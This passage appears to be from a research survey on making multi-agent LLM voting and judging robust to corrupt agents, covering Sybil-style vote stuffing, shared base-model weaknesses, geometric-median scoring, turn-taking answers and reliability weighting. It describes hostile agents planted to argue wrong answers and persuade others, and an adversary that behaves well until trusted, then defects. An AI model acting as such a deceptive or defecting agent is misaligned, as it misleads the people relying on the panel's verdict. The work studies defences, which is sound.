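A hundred honest voters who are each right 80% of the time will split about 80 to 20, a lead of 60 votes for the right answer. Sixty hostile votes would cancel that lead. In general, it takes about *n*(2*p* − 1) hostile votes to cancel the lead of *n* honest voters who are each right with probability *p*. An attacker on a human electorate would have to recruit sixty people. With AI agents, one person can supply sixty votes at little cost if nobody checks who is behind them, and enlarging the honest panel only increases the number of agents the attacker needs.

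He and Yu require agents to register and to sign their votes. A signature shows which registered agent cast a vote, but not whether the same person controls thirty others. To guard against multiplied identities, a group therefore has to limit votes per principal rather than per agent. Berdoz and colleagues assume that agents cannot forge identities, so their results don't cover this danger.

A group can also be misled without hostile members, because copies of one base model tend to make the same mistakes. An input that misleads one copy will probably mislead most of them, so if five of nine agents share a base model, one misleading document can cause a wrong majority. The *f* in the tolerance formula should therefore be the largest share of votes with a common weakness. If nine agents run on three base models, three agents to each, and an input misleads one of the models, the panel is right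 65.5% of the time even if the other six agents are independent (the row with three hostile voters in the first table). With nine different base models and one of them misled, it is right 94.4% of the time.

Different base models can share weaknesses too. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) found that inputs that misled one open model often misled others. A mixed committee of seven still cut the inputs' success rate to 19.3%, from 73.8% against the most vulnerable model alone. Attackers look for inputs on which agents fail together, so correlations measured on ordinary questions may understate the risk. He and Yu respond by treating agents from one model family as highly, and possibly perfectly, correlated unless there is good evidence otherwise.

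### Combining scores when some judges are corrupt

Judges' scores are usually averaged, and one bad score can move an average a long way. If four judges give 7, 8, 8 and 7 out of 10 and a fifth gives 0, the mean is 6 and the median is 7. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. When each judge gives a single score, this is the ordinary median. When judges rate several qualities at once, it can differ from the median of each quality taken separately. A judge who gives 0 for one quality and 5 for another may look unremarkable on each scale, but the pair can be far from everyone else's.

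The method rests on a geometric fact. If at least a share 1 − α of the scores lie within a distance *d* of the truth, and α is below one half, then the geometric median lies within

d(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

of the truth, wherever the other scores are. With 30% of the judges corrupt and the rest within *d*, the error is at most 1.11*d*.

No independence is needed for that step. It matters for the next one, which is to show that enough honest judges will be close to the truth. Acharya and colleagues' main theorem assumes that judges err independently once the truth is fixed. A second version allows correlation and holds with probability at least

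1 − 1/(β²m),

where *m* is the effective number of judges and β is a safety margin smaller than one half. This is above zero only if *m* is greater than 4. But the correlations they measured, 0.45 to 0.53, keep *m* below about 2.2 however many judges there are. For judges this similar, the probability guarantee is empty at any panel size. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that it "degenerates" for their own panels of three.

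The geometric median can still work in practice. In one test with three small judges, 30% of the judges' ratings were replaced at random with extreme values. The typical error on a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.18 with the geometric median and 1.45 with the mean. Without corruption, the geometric median was at most 6.4% less accurate than the mean. Its largest gains came when the corrupt scores were far outside the scale, where a simple range check would have caught them.

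They corrupted each judge separately, so the experiment didn't test what happens when judges share a weakness. If one input makes two of three judges give the same wrong scores, the geometric median equals those wrong scores. Jo and Park's system combines scores the same way and assumes that most evaluators are honest.

### What a count of final answers cannot do

Suppose three of five voters choose A and two choose B. If A is right and the two B voters are corrupt, a rule that withstands corrupt minorities must usually pick A. If B is right and the three A voters are corrupt, the votes are the same, so the rule still usually picks A, which is now wrong. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) uses this argument to prove that no rule based only on final answers can withstand both a corrupt minority and a slight corrupt majority if it treats all voters alike and all answers alike.

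The proof assumes that every honest voter is right. If honest voters can be wrong, the tolerance formula sets a lower limit. Giving the voters unequal weights doesn't solve the problem, because a rule that gives the two B voters enough weight to decide the result fails when those two are the corrupt ones.

*The Consensus Trap* avoids the barrier by using the agents' reasoning as well as their answers. Five agents take turns adding up to 100 tokens to one unfinished answer, so an honest agent can correct a mistake before the others build on it. They produce five answers this way and take a vote among them. To corrupt an agent, the researchers told it privately that a certain wrong answer was correct. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B on a set of algebra problems.

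| Corrupt agents among the five | Separate answers, then vote | Taking turns, then vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 68.5% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 46.9% |

Across five models and six sets of problems, taking turns added 25.1 percentage points when most agents were corrupt and 0.1 when few were. Ordinary debate, in which agents read each other's complete answers, gained only 4.0 points over a vote when most agents were corrupt and lost 5.2 when few were.

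In theory, the shared answer improves on average as long as the corrupt share is below

R/(R + D),

where *R* is the least good that an honest turn does on average and *D* is the most harm that a corrupt turn does on average. Honest agents don't have to err independently for this. But every honest turn has to help on average, which would be false on a question where the honest agents share a misconception. The problems also all had answers that an agent could check by reasoning.

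On 32 of the problems, an honest turn helped about seven times as much as a corrupt turn hurt. The corrupt agents had a wrong hint but no instruction to deceive anyone, and they could drop the hint after reading a correct calculation. Llama 4 Scout was right more than half the time on five of the six sets, even when all five agents had the wrong hint. Agents that tried to deceive the others would probably do more damage.

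Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, propose a defence for agents that communicate without a central organiser. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards up to a set number of those it rates below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. They tested the defence on 100 mathematics problems with four strong agents, two weak ones and one hostile one. On one network, the strong agents' accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. With an earlier method that relied on each agent's reported confidence, it fell from 79% to 48%, unsurprisingly, since the hostile agent always reported complete confidence.

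Lee and colleagues' guarantee requires a well-connected network in which no reliable agent has more than *F* bad neighbours. An honest agent with a wrong answer counts as bad. So although the guarantee doesn't assume independence, a question that most honest agents get wrong can break the condition without any attack.

### Learning which voters to distrust

A group that knows how often each member has been right can gain more by using hostile votes than by discarding them. The Nitzan–Paroush method gives a voter who is usually wrong a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other side. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) expresses doubt that people would accept this, but a program that counts AI agents' votes can do it without the agents' consent.

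*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) tested this method on panels of three models that discussed each question for three rounds. About 25 questions with known answers were enough to estimate each member's reliability. Hostile members, instructed to argue for a wrong answer, had an estimated reliability of 18% to 24%, compared with 55% to 66% for honest members. The weight is −1.39 at 20% reliability and +0.41 at 60%, so the group learns more from one hostile vote than from one honest vote. The table shows accuracy on yes-or-no claims.

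| How the group combined the record | No hostile members | One of three | Two of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| One reliability for each member | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| Separate error rates for each answer | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| Logistic regression, a standard statistical method | 75.1% | 81.4% | 86.5% |
| Dawid and Skene's method, without known answers | 65.9% | 66.4% | 17.8% |

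The best method was more accurate with two hostile members than with none, because those members avoided the right answer so consistently that their votes helped identify it. Logistic regression did nearly as well here, and better on a set of four-option questions, so having known answers seems to matter more than the choice of method. Without known answers, Dawid and Skene's procedure treated the two hostile members, who agreed with each other, as reliable.

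Stan and Napoletano treat everything the members say as independent evidence once the truth and each member's reliability are fixed, which they call an idealisation. This assumption made the group overconfident on questions with more than two answers, and they corrected that by scaling down the evidence. It did more harm when hostile arguments persuaded honest members to change sides. Using only the opening answers raised the accuracy of the method with one reliability per member from about 74% to 93% against two hostile members. Discussion therefore helped the attackers, whereas in *The Consensus Trap* it helped the honest minority. The difference is probably that Stan and Napoletano's hostile agents were trying to persuade.

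The weights work only if a hostile member misbehaves while the group is checking its record, and then keeps the same seat and habits. An adversary that behaves well until the group trusts it will at first get a positive weight, and one that moves from seat to seat leaves no clear record. The weights also don't help when a new kind of misleading input leads several honest agents to the wrong answer at once. The group could not foresee this from those agents' records, and their good records would give the wrong answer extra weight.
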